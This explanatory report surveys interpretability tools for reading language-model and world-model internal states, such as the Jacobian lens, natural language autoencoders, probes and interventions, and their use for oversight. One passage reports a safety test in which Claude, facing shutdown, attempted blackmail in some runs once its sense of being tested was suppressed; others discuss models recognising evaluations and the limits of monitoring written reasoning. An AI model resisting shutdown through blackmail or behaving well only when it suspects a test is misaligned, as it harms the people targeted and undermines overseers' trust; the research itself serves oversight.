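In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measure the difference in coordinates and correct for it. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the state h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and token position t. A slight increase in one number in that state changes each number in the final state by some amount, at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change.

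A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up what a state generally disposes the model to write with how that particular prompt happens to use it. The team therefore averaged over one thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, which they drew from text resembling the model's original training data:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Effects that recur across unrelated contexts survive the averaging, and most of the others wash out. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read a state, the lens applies

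lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ converts the state into the final layer's coordinates, norm is the model's rescaling step, and W_U scores every token. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of the words that this state tends to make the model write, now or later. In the toy model, J_ℓ would put the two numbers back in order, and "cup" would rank first. On Gemma, the J-lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens detects the animal.

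The arithmetic also shows why a hidden recoding does no harm here. If a linear map M turns h_ℓ into Mh_ℓ, the Jacobian becomes J_ℓM⁻¹, and

J_ℓM⁻¹ · Mh_ℓ = J_ℓh_ℓ

Two language models that differ only in how they encode the same internal states give the same list of words when read through their Jacobians. An engineer could also compute Jacobians for a world model, but they would map its internal states to pixels, motor commands or another latent state without labels.

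Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with other methods on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model had to work out. The J-lens found the concept more often than the logit lens on all six, though only modestly more often on two. It also outperformed the tuned lens, an older method that learns to predict the model's final output from each layer and so tends to show the final answer rather than the steps leading to it. As few as ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to outperform the other methods.

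In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein as a string of letters. The J-lens returned words for what the protein does, while the tuned lens returned the next letter of the sequence. Claude's training data presumably included text about such proteins, so the model could connect the letters with words. The genome model Evo 2 has only the DNA alphabet as its vocabulary, so the J-lens would rank letters there, even if the model internally represented what a gene does.

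### Swapping France for China

A word list might only reflect a decision the model makes elsewhere. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the state and checked whether the model's answers changed. Each word has a lens vector at each layer, which is its row of the matrix W_UJ_ℓ. To swap "France" and "China", they measured how much of the state lies along each word's vector, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the state unchanged.

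The team made this swap while asking Claude for France's capital, language and continent. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. One edit changed all three answers, so the computations behind them evidently read the country from the same place.

The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 swaps. The model's top answer fitted the new concept in 76 swaps, or 40%, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were more common when the original concept had been weak in the lens. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for the number words. Either way, a word's absence from the list is poor evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

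Swaps worked better on questions with a hidden middle step. Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer in 70% of trials. Swapping the concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" vector already contains a bit of "8".

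The same tools can check whether a model behaves well only because it treats the situation as a test. In a scenario that Anthropic uses for safety testing, the model manages an executive's email and learns that he is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the team removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13. The share of runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

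Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation and repeated some of the experiments on an open model. His review appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda was less convinced by the blackmail result than by the swaps. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what it has written affects what it does next, so the experiment can't show whether the change in behavior comes from removing an unstated suspicion or from keeping the model from stating it. He considers the lens good for generating hypotheses but less good for confirming them.

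### What the word lists leave out

The J-lens has one vector per token, but many concepts don't fit in a single token. Claude's vocabulary splits "blackmail", so the lens shows only "black", and it shows "photosynthesis" as "phot". The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess that the model is counting a spider's legs. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that averages the model's states just before each of about 12,700 common words, and it can recover the full word "blackmail". But someone has to choose those words in advance, and the extension sometimes skips ahead to the model's final answer, as the tuned lens does.

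In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether an averaged matrix is too crude an approximation of so many later layers. One experiment, which didn't use the lens, suggests that the model itself changes at about that depth. The team fed Claude blends of two country names, such as 60% one and 40% the other. In early layers, the state shifted smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it switched abruptly to one country or the other.

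Critics doubt that the boundaries are so clear in general. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* relays the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's objection that open models show no distinct early, middle and late bands when run with Anthropic's own code. Hoel also points out that the plain logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and Gurnee and colleagues concede this.

The most serious gap for oversight is processing that doesn't appear in the word list. About 25 lens vectors are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's states. In one test, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal states. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish,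 so it was using the fact that the text was Spanish through some route that the swap didn't affect.

In another test, Claude continued a text with line breaks at the right width, which requires keeping track of each line's length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens as it did so. Numbers did appear when the team asked for the line's length, and a swap then changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful habit could also be absent from the word lists if training had reinforced it enough, and they don't claim that watching the lists is sufficient to monitor a model.

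Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the study, compare this with the limits of human introspection. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. Asking the model directly therefore doesn't make up for what the lens misses.

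### Translating states into sentences

A sentence can express relations that a word list can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a state from the original model and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, which the team scores as

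variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the states)

This is the same scale as the R² of a probe, so 1 is a perfect copy.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The team keeps them readable by first training both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the source texts, then penalising the verbalizer if its writing drifts too far. Training on the summaries alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

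The team then tested whether the descriptions were faithful. They used prompts where they knew roughly what the state should contain, such as a user's occupation, and found that the descriptions revealed more of it as training went on. Some gains were small. On one test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The team also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code that only looked like English. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction score dropped only slightly, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

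Another check was to edit the description of a model's state and see whether the model's output changed. Before writing the second line of a couplet, Opus 4.6 appeared to be planning to rhyme on "rabbit". The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's state. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

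False claims are still common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* summarises the results for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder: 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to catch the errors with the reconstructor. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim. They recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

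*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a stronger case against trusting the reconstruction score. It describes two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One began with ordinary summaries from Claude, and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false claims. After training, their reconstruction scores were 0.70 and 0.68. But only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims were true of the text, down from 21% before the reconstruction training, and only 0.7% of the second's were true.

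A likely reason is that both autoencoders usually name the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstruction score depends mostly on the paragraph about that word, which comes last in each description. An autoencoder trained only on those last paragraphs still scored 0.67. The experiment used a small, dated model and a fifth of the usual documents, and the Opus 4.6 descriptions are far more accurate. But the Opus 4.6 autoencoder has a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, which also suggests that the score is a poor guide to whether a description is true.

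Outside confirmation therefore matters more than the score. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers looked for a cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

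Evidence about what a model suspects is harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised an evaluation. In ordinary conversations the figure was under 1%. The true rate can't be checked directly, but the measured rate fell when the researchers rewrote tests to look more realistic, as it should if the method works.

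The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it can already write. Developers would have to connect a copy of V-JEPA 2 to a language model before it could write, as Meta's team did to make V-JEPA 2 answer questions about video. The descriptions would then depend on how well the language model had learned to put V-JEPA 2's states into words.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this text, often called a chain of thought, without any lens. V-JEPA 2-AC produces no such text. A chain of thought is good evidence to the extent that the model needs it to reach the answer, and an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some sign that models do. They gave Sonnet 4.5 school maths problems while removing the ten most active lens directions at each token, apart from those for words the model was about to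 write. Its scores held up much better when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. The written steps seem to replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in its internal state.

Models can do quite a lot of working out without writing it down, though. When asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 and writes nothing else. The J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list at successively later layers. An overseer who read only the text would see the answer but none of the steps.

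Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Nanda argues in his review that written reasoning is useful for monitoring because it lets a model take many more sequential steps than it could internally, so the model benefits from putting intermediate results in the text, especially on the hardest tasks. Larger and more capable models can do more of this work internally, and he doesn't expect monitoring of the text to work forever. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, drew on 25 expert interviews in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* to describe how oversight more broadly could deteriorate.

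Nanda sees tools that read internal states as a complement and backup to written reasoning, but the computation they require varies widely. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest running it at scale to flag transcripts for review. An autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every state it reads, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

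## How researchers read the internal states of world models

JEPA models produce neither word lists nor written reasoning. In July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concluded that such designs are "inherently opaque". *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) gives two reasons. When a JEPA system fails, an investigator has no output to examine, only the consequence, such as a broken cup. Training also discards information that doesn't help reduce the loss, and an investigator can't trace what it discarded.

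According to the same primer, Nabla, a clinical AI company that has partnered with LeCun's AMI Labs, takes a nearly opposite view. It expects these systems to leave a clearer audit trail than language models do, because they reason over an explicit internal state. An engineer can record every number in a latent state at every step, but working out what the numbers mean is much harder. Researchers have four main tools for this: probes, decoders, sparse autoencoders and interventions.

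In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to existing software tools, which assume a language model that processes a sequence of tokens, with no actions, environment steps or rollouts. Researchers therefore rewrite their code for each new world model and struggle to compare results. The paper's toolkit, WorldModelLens, requires every model to provide four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state, supply a starting state, and draw a sample from the latent distribution. Decoders and reward predictors are optional because some models, such as I-JEPA, which learns from still images, have neither. An analysis written for the four functions should then run on any model. The toolkit can also replay a recorded rollout with some internal values changed and show how the predicted future differs.

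The WorldModelLens toolkit slows each step by about 12% even when nobody is using it, which its developers consider low enough to leave it running inside a robot's control loop. So far they have run the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, which takes no actions, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the toolkit works for robots.

### What a probe score measures

Researchers fit a probe to predict a quantity from a model's latent states, using true values that usually come from a simulator, and test it on examples left out of the fitting. A linear probe can only recover what can be read from the state as a weighted sum. A small neural network recovers more, but it may compute part of the answer itself. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) used both kinds. For LeWorldModel, it also gave the network three consecutive latent states, which helps it estimate speed.

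A probe's high score can come from the input and the probe itself rather than from anything the model learned. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained small networks on a toy world called Rayworld, where two discs drift at constant speed and the network receives only a strip of brightness values along a fan of rays. Neural-network probes recovered the discs' positions and velocities with an R² of at least 0.88. On a network with random weights, the same probes scored within 0.03 of the trained network's results in every version of the world except one, where the discs vanished for several frames at a time and a network had to carry their positions forward. Without comparing a trained model to an untrained one, an overseer may mistake information in the input for something the model learned.

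Results also depend on which numbers the probe reads. Dreamer represents part of its state as a probability distribution and samples from it to continue a rollout. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tried six places to attach a probe at four stages of training. Only the distribution passed at all four stages. The sample, the running memory and the two combined never passed, although rollouts run on them.

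Researchers can guard against a misleading probe by testing it on scenes unlike those used to fit it. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) did this with video generators, using probes that read physical quantities from the patches covering an object. The probes partly generalized to new scenes and arrangements of objects.

### Where physics becomes readable in V-JEPA 2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of two kinds of large video encoder, V-JEPA 2 (in three sizes) and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing the pixels of masked patches. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to the internal state averaged over all patches, and a more flexible probe that kept the patches separate.

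The first task used IntPhys, a set of computer-rendered clips in matched pairs. In each pair, one clip is physically possible, and the other contains an impossible event at a single frame: an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone, or a trajectory reverses. No single frame looks wrong, so telling the clips apart requires information from before and after the event.

In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes were correct about 50% of the time, which is chance level. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%, at the same relative depth in all three sizes of the model. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably.

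Probe accuracy peaked in the middle third of the network and then declined towards the output. The planner in V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot system, compares the encoder's final outputs, so an overseer who probes the middle layers may find physical information that the planner can't use as easily.

For the second task, the team rendered videos of a single ball whose speed, acceleration and direction of motion they controlled exactly. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction of motion became readable only in the emergence zone. Acceleration was readable at least as early as velocity, so the encoder doesn't seem to compute velocity first and derive acceleration from it.

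Heading and plausibility become readable at the same depth, which suggests that the encoder might use one to judge the other. To check, Joseph and colleagues measured the angle between the sets of latent directions that the probes rely on. At 0° two probes would read the same part of the state, and at 90° they would read entirely separate parts. The angle between plausibility and heading was 69°, and between plausibility and speed it was 81°. For two single directions, the shared portion is the squared cosine of the angle:

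cos² 69° ≈ 0.13 and cos² 81° ≈ 0.02

The measured overlaps were 7–13% for heading and under 3% for speed, about what randomly chosen parts of the state would give. An overseer who confirms that V-JEPA 2 represents a ball's heading correctly therefore learns very little about how it distinguishes possible events from impossible ones.

The two abilities depend on some of the same parts of the network. Attention heads are the parts that move information between patches, and some of those in the emergence zone draw mainly on patches close together in space and time. The team blocked this local attention and repeated the tests.

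| Local attention blocked | Heading (R²) | Possible or impossible | Recognising still images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| In space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| In time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| In both, over a smaller neighbourhood | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking local attention badly damaged both physical tasks but left image recognition almost intact. Blocking temporal attention reduced plausibility judgements to near chance while heading stayed fairly readable, and the combined block had the opposite pattern.

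These results go against a strong reading of "inherently opaque", because people can recover plausibility and heading from V-JEPA 2 even though it never received labels for either. But Joseph and colleagues studied only the encoder, not the dynamics model that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. They also didn't test contact or force, which matter a great deal when a robot holds a cup.

### How a decoded picture can mislead

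Anyone can look at a decoded image without fitting a probe first. Researchers can add a decoder to a finished model that lacks one, as Maes and colleagues did for LeWorldModel. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes a JEPA design that makes predictions at several levels. After training the model, the researchers froze it and trained a small network to redraw each frame from a single latent state. The paper describes this decoder as "for visualization only".

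A decoder of this kind learns to minimise the average squared error of its pixels. When the latent state doesn't specify a detail, the decoder does this by producing an average of the training images that fit the state. A sharp worktop in the picture may therefore come from what the decoder learned about worktops in training, not from the state. If the gripper is blurred, the state may lack its angle, or the decoder may simply have failed to extract it. The planner never uses the picture, so its behaviour can't show which explanation is right.

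*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is safer to judge video-generating models by their output than by their internal states, using three video diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, using a network that works on a compressed form of the video. To find the internal states that correspond to an existing clip, the researchers ran this process backwards, from the clip to noise, and recorded every layer along the way. They then fitted linear probes to these states to separate possible clips from impossible ones.

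Probes on WAN-1.3B, the smallest of the three, were right 81.27% of the time, averaged over layers and over two benchmarks, compared with 71.36% for the smallest version of V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues' higher numbers come from the best layers on one benchmark. Probes on the compressed video that enters the network did no better than chance. The compressed video must contain the evidence, since it can be turned back into a clip that a person could judge, but the answer became linearly readable only after the network processed the video.

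Video generators often produce motion that breaks physical laws, but according to the paper's subtitle, these models "know more than they show". A model can therefore generate impossible motion even when its internal states distinguish possible from impossible events. The evidence is somewhat indirect because the accuracy figures come from benchmark clips, not the generators' own mistakes. It remains unclear whether WAN's internal states reflect an error while WAN is making it.

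A good reconstruction can also mislead researchers about the states that produced it. Esmati and colleagues repeated the backward run with 20 steps instead of 100. Running forwards from the recovered noise still reproduced the original video with only a mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy on the intermediate states fell from 0.82 to 0.57, close to chance. Someone comparing the two reconstructions would have had little reason to suspect that one set of states had lost most of the physical information a probe could read.

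### Features without names

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large collection of latent states, which it tries to rewrite as combinations of a few reusable parts, called features. In its basic form it minimises

loss = ‖x − Wf‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is a latent state and f is a long list of feature strengths. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the latent space. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero, so each state uses only a few features. A person then looks at the examples that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what it represents.

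The method became popular through language models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes how Bricken and colleagues used it in 2023 to find features for specific text patterns in a single-layer language model. Turning on selected features steered the model towards writing those patterns. Naming a feature is relatively easy when the examples are text. Ten video clips that activate the same feature might all show a ball moving left, a red object and a tilted camera, and someone has to make new clips to find out which of these the feature responds to.

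Researchers have used sparse autoencoders on world models much less often than probes. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli trained one on a single encoder layer and then held the features tied to a concept, such as an object's position, at chosen values. The experiment didn't involve the predictor, so it covered positions and angles but not motion. Motion would probably be harder, because sparse autoencoders work best when each concept has its own direction in the model's activations, and Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 spreads heading over a ring of neurons, each tuned to a different angle. A sparse autoencoder would probably split heading into many features, each covering a narrow range of angles, which researchers would then have to recombine.

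### From reading a state to changing it

A network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does, so researchers also use interventions to test whether the network uses that information. Because people often mistake correlations for causes, *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for models that score language models' answers, returns correlational and causal results as different data types.

Joseph and colleagues tried to change the heading that V-JEPA 2's state represents. They first counted the directions involved by repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction from the state until probe accuracy fell to chance. Heading required about 40 to 50 probes in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output, while plausibility required about 20. Pushing the state along one probe's direction left the decoded heading more than 80° from the target, but pushing along all of them at once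 brought the error below 0.5°. In language models, by contrast, a single direction is often enough to control even complex behaviour, such as refusing a request.

A small example shows how a quantity can be easy to read and hard to change. Suppose a model stores a heading θ in 20 pairs of numbers, each equal to (cos θ, sin θ), and its next layer averages the pairs. A probe can read the heading perfectly from any one pair. Now try to turn the heading from 0° to 90° by changing one pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The average becomes (0.95, 0.05), which is a heading of

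arctan(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3°

Changing ten pairs gives 45°, and reaching 90° requires changing all 20. An overseer who found and edited one readable pair would have barely altered the model's course.

Joseph and colleagues measured their success with a probe, so they showed that the probe read a new heading from the edited state, but not that V-JEPA 2 then predicts a ball moving that way. The same problem is more serious in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026), because the same probe supplied the edit and measured its effect. Alam fitted a plausibility probe at layer 5 of VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer encoder, scaled the probe's weights w to a vector v of length 1, and added α times v to the internal state. At α = 5 the average probability of "impossible" rose from 0.595 to 1.0, and at α = −5 it fell to about 0. Of the 72 test clips, 25% changed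 category at α = 5 and 75% at α = −5, because the probe had labelled about three-quarters of the clips impossible before the edit.

Much of this effect follows from arithmetic. If h is the averaged state at layer 5, the probe's score after the edit is

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α‖w‖

so a large enough α has to change the answer, whatever the encoder does with plausibility. Alam also reports that the edit works at layers 0 to 5 and has no effect at layers 6 to 11, and concludes that the physics representation is localised. But the probe reads layer 5, which has finished its work before layer 6 begins, so an edit at a later layer couldn't have affected it. The edits at layers 0 to 4 are better evidence, because they passed through real layers and still flipped the same 25% of clips. The probe itself was right only 70.1% of the time at layer 5, against 69.8% at layer 0, so this small model shows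 nothing like the jump in V-JEPA 2.

Brodjian and colleagues used a stricter test. They compared the model's next prediction after an edit with what a simulator produces after the same edit. Their score runs from −1, if the prediction still matches the unedited world, to +1, if it matches the edited one. In the game Othello, edits along probe directions scored about +0.8. In Rayworld they failed, and the best scored −0.10, although the probe's R² was 0.87. After an edit that moved a disc, the linear probe read the new position exactly, but the predicted frame did not change to match.

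The team then trained a network in the other direction, from the simulator's true state to the latent numbers, and overwrote one layer with its output. This inverse map scored +0.59, so the model's state could be edited successfully, but not along the directions the probes had found. Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the Rayworld model builds up the next frame layer by layer without ever storing the discs' positions as such. In a version of Rayworld with eight rays, they retrained the model to predict frames from changing viewpoints, which requires it to use a single state for every view. The score for linear probe edits then rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

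### Edits that last through a rollout

A planner needs more than one correct prediction. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) changed a latent state once and then ran the model for 12 steps without new observations. Their model uses a latent state of 192 numbers to track two discs that can collide. It receives noisy numerical measurements of the discs, not video. Its training data included pairs of trajectories that were identical until the researchers changed one disc's velocity.

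For 1,024 such pairs, they subtracted one latent state from the other at the moment of the change and looked for the few directions that best summarised the differences. A fitted formula then converted the discs' current state and a requested change of velocity into an amount c along each direction:

z* = z + Uc

The columns of U are the directions, and z* is the edited state. One or two directions were too few. Four was the smallest number that met the success criteria the team had set in advance.

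The procedure was repeated on three newly trained models. The edited rollout met every criterion in 87%, 100% and 71% of cases when the discs didn't collide, and in 91%, 92% and 97% when they did. Two of the three models passed, and the third failed because its 71% was too low. Random edits of the same size failed on all three models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong moment didn't produce the requested future either.

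When the team tried to change a disc's position, the intended edit passed the basic test in every model, but so did a random edit and no edit at all. Without those controls, the intended edit would have looked like a success.

Four directions are far fewer than the dozens that Joseph and colleagues needed, but the two results don't conflict, because this model is tiny and had seen edited trajectories in training. The four directions are not where the model keeps velocity, since about 98% of the edit's influence had spread to the rest of the latent state within one step. The method also requires a simulator that can rerun the same scene with one velocity changed, and nobody has one for a real kitchen.

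Another way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it. In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) suppressed the latent directions that their probes used and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. The clearest result was for contact, where suppression made predictions of collisions worse. Suppressing directions related to hidden objects also affected predictions while an object was out of sight, but the effects of the control edits weren't clearly different from those of the targeted edit.

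Even within one model, the layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the best place to intervene on it. In WAN-1.3B, Esmati and colleagues found that plausibility was most readable at block 22 of 30. When they added noise to one block at a time during generation, noise in blocks 3 to 5 reduced the plausibility of the resulting video the most.

### Readable but unused, and never labelled

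*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) gives evidence that a model can score well on probes and still plan poorly. It compared four versions of LeWorldModel on PushT, a simulated pushing task. Linear probes recovered the true state about equally well from all four, with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, but planning succeeded in 49.3% of trials with the worst version and 92.7% with the best. Vakalis found a related gap in a simulated running robot. Probes could read the robot's current speed from LeWorldModel, but the model predicted how actions would change that speed less accurately than a baseline that assumed no change.

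Probes also detect only what researchers choose to look for. A robot's developers may fit accurate probes for a cup's position, the gripper's force and the arm's speed. But if the model has also learned to treat a child's hand as another object to push, no probe will reveal this until someone suspects it and collects labelled examples.

An overseer has less need to decide in advance what to look for in a language model than in a world model. The Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" in Claude although nobody had trained a probe for suspicion. Its word list has gaps, but it can reveal concepts the overseer didn't expect. Among the tools for world models, a decoder comes closest to this, since a person may notice an unexpected object, such as a glass, in the decoded picture. However, the picture doesn't show grip force or which objects the planner's choice depends on. Sparse autoencoders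 can also reveal something unexpected, provided that someone recognises what an unlabelled feature means.

Tran's point about lost information therefore applies mainly to quantities that nobody has named. Once a quantity is named, researchers can compare the probe with a network trained directly on the observations, as Tan and colleagues did for stiffness. WorldModelLens can also match latent states against text through CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, so an overseer can search for a concept by typing it. The overseer does not need to label examples of each concept, but still has to think of the concept, and CLIP has to have learned it in training.

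## Whether the concepts that models learn match human ones

How much an overseer can learn from probes depends on how closely a model's concepts resemble human ones. A model may represent a concept people already have a word for, such as speed, or one they lack but could learn from examples. It may also predict well without representing anything people could state as a concept. Chess, proteins and planetary orbits offer some of the best evidence, because researchers can compare what a model learned in these areas with a large body of human knowledge.

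### Chess concepts in a program that never saw a human game

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games. It isn't a world model in the full sense, because it looks ahead using the rules of the game rather than a learned dynamics model. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in its network. Earlier studies had found human-like concepts in neural networks, but those networks had learned from human-made data, which could explain the resemblance.

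AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for every move and an expected result for the game. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number, such as 1 or 0 for "has both bishops" or a score for "king safety". They took the king safety score from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules. They added 116 concepts of their own, then fitted linear probes at each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points in training.

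Many probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so their success on the trained network reflects something it learned. Scores rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, scores typically rose through the first ten blocks and then levelled off.

Piece values are the clearest case. Beginners learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns. The team fitted

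expected result ≈ tanh(w₁·pawns + w₂·knights + w₃·bishops + w₄·rooks + w₅·queens)

where each word stands for one side's surplus of that piece, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Relative to the pawn's weight, the other weights settled close to the conventional values after about 128,000 steps, although nobody had given AlphaZero those values. King safety and mobility began to matter later than piece values did. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw these measurements, and he described much the same order.

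AlphaZero's concepts only partly match human ones. "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" found that probes for Stockfish's "threats" score improved and then got worse as AlphaZero grew stronger. The paper also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human labels, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later blocks. All the probe positions came from human games, so the probes may fit less well on positions that only AlphaZero would reach.

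*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in another chess network of grandmaster strength. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien". Accuracy could also fall because the deeper layers no longer use the concept and are instead selecting a move, which McGrath and colleagues consider possible for AlphaZero's later blocks.

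These studies had an advantage that few others will have, because chess players have spent centuries naming concepts and programmers had already turned many of them into formulas, as in the chess engine Stockfish. Nobody has written comparable formulas for everyday settings such as kitchens.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the same program for concepts that human players lack. They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's latent space that accounts for AlphaZero's preference for one plan over another. From any position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it chooses and others that it rejects. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's state after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its state at the same point in a rejected line.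 The team looked for a v with few non-zero entries such that

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Whatever v represents, the chosen plan has more of it at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

This method yields many candidates, and some restate known ideas or apply to only one position. The team therefore started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training seemed more likely to be new to people.

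Next they checked whether another program could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the remaining concepts, a short course of examples could bring the student to a level that AlphaZero had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play to reach.

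Finally, the team filtered the concepts for novelty. They fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions in each set of latent states. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed v more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games, however many directions they used. That removed another 27.1%, which would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

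Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts, three or four each. Each player tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
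|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
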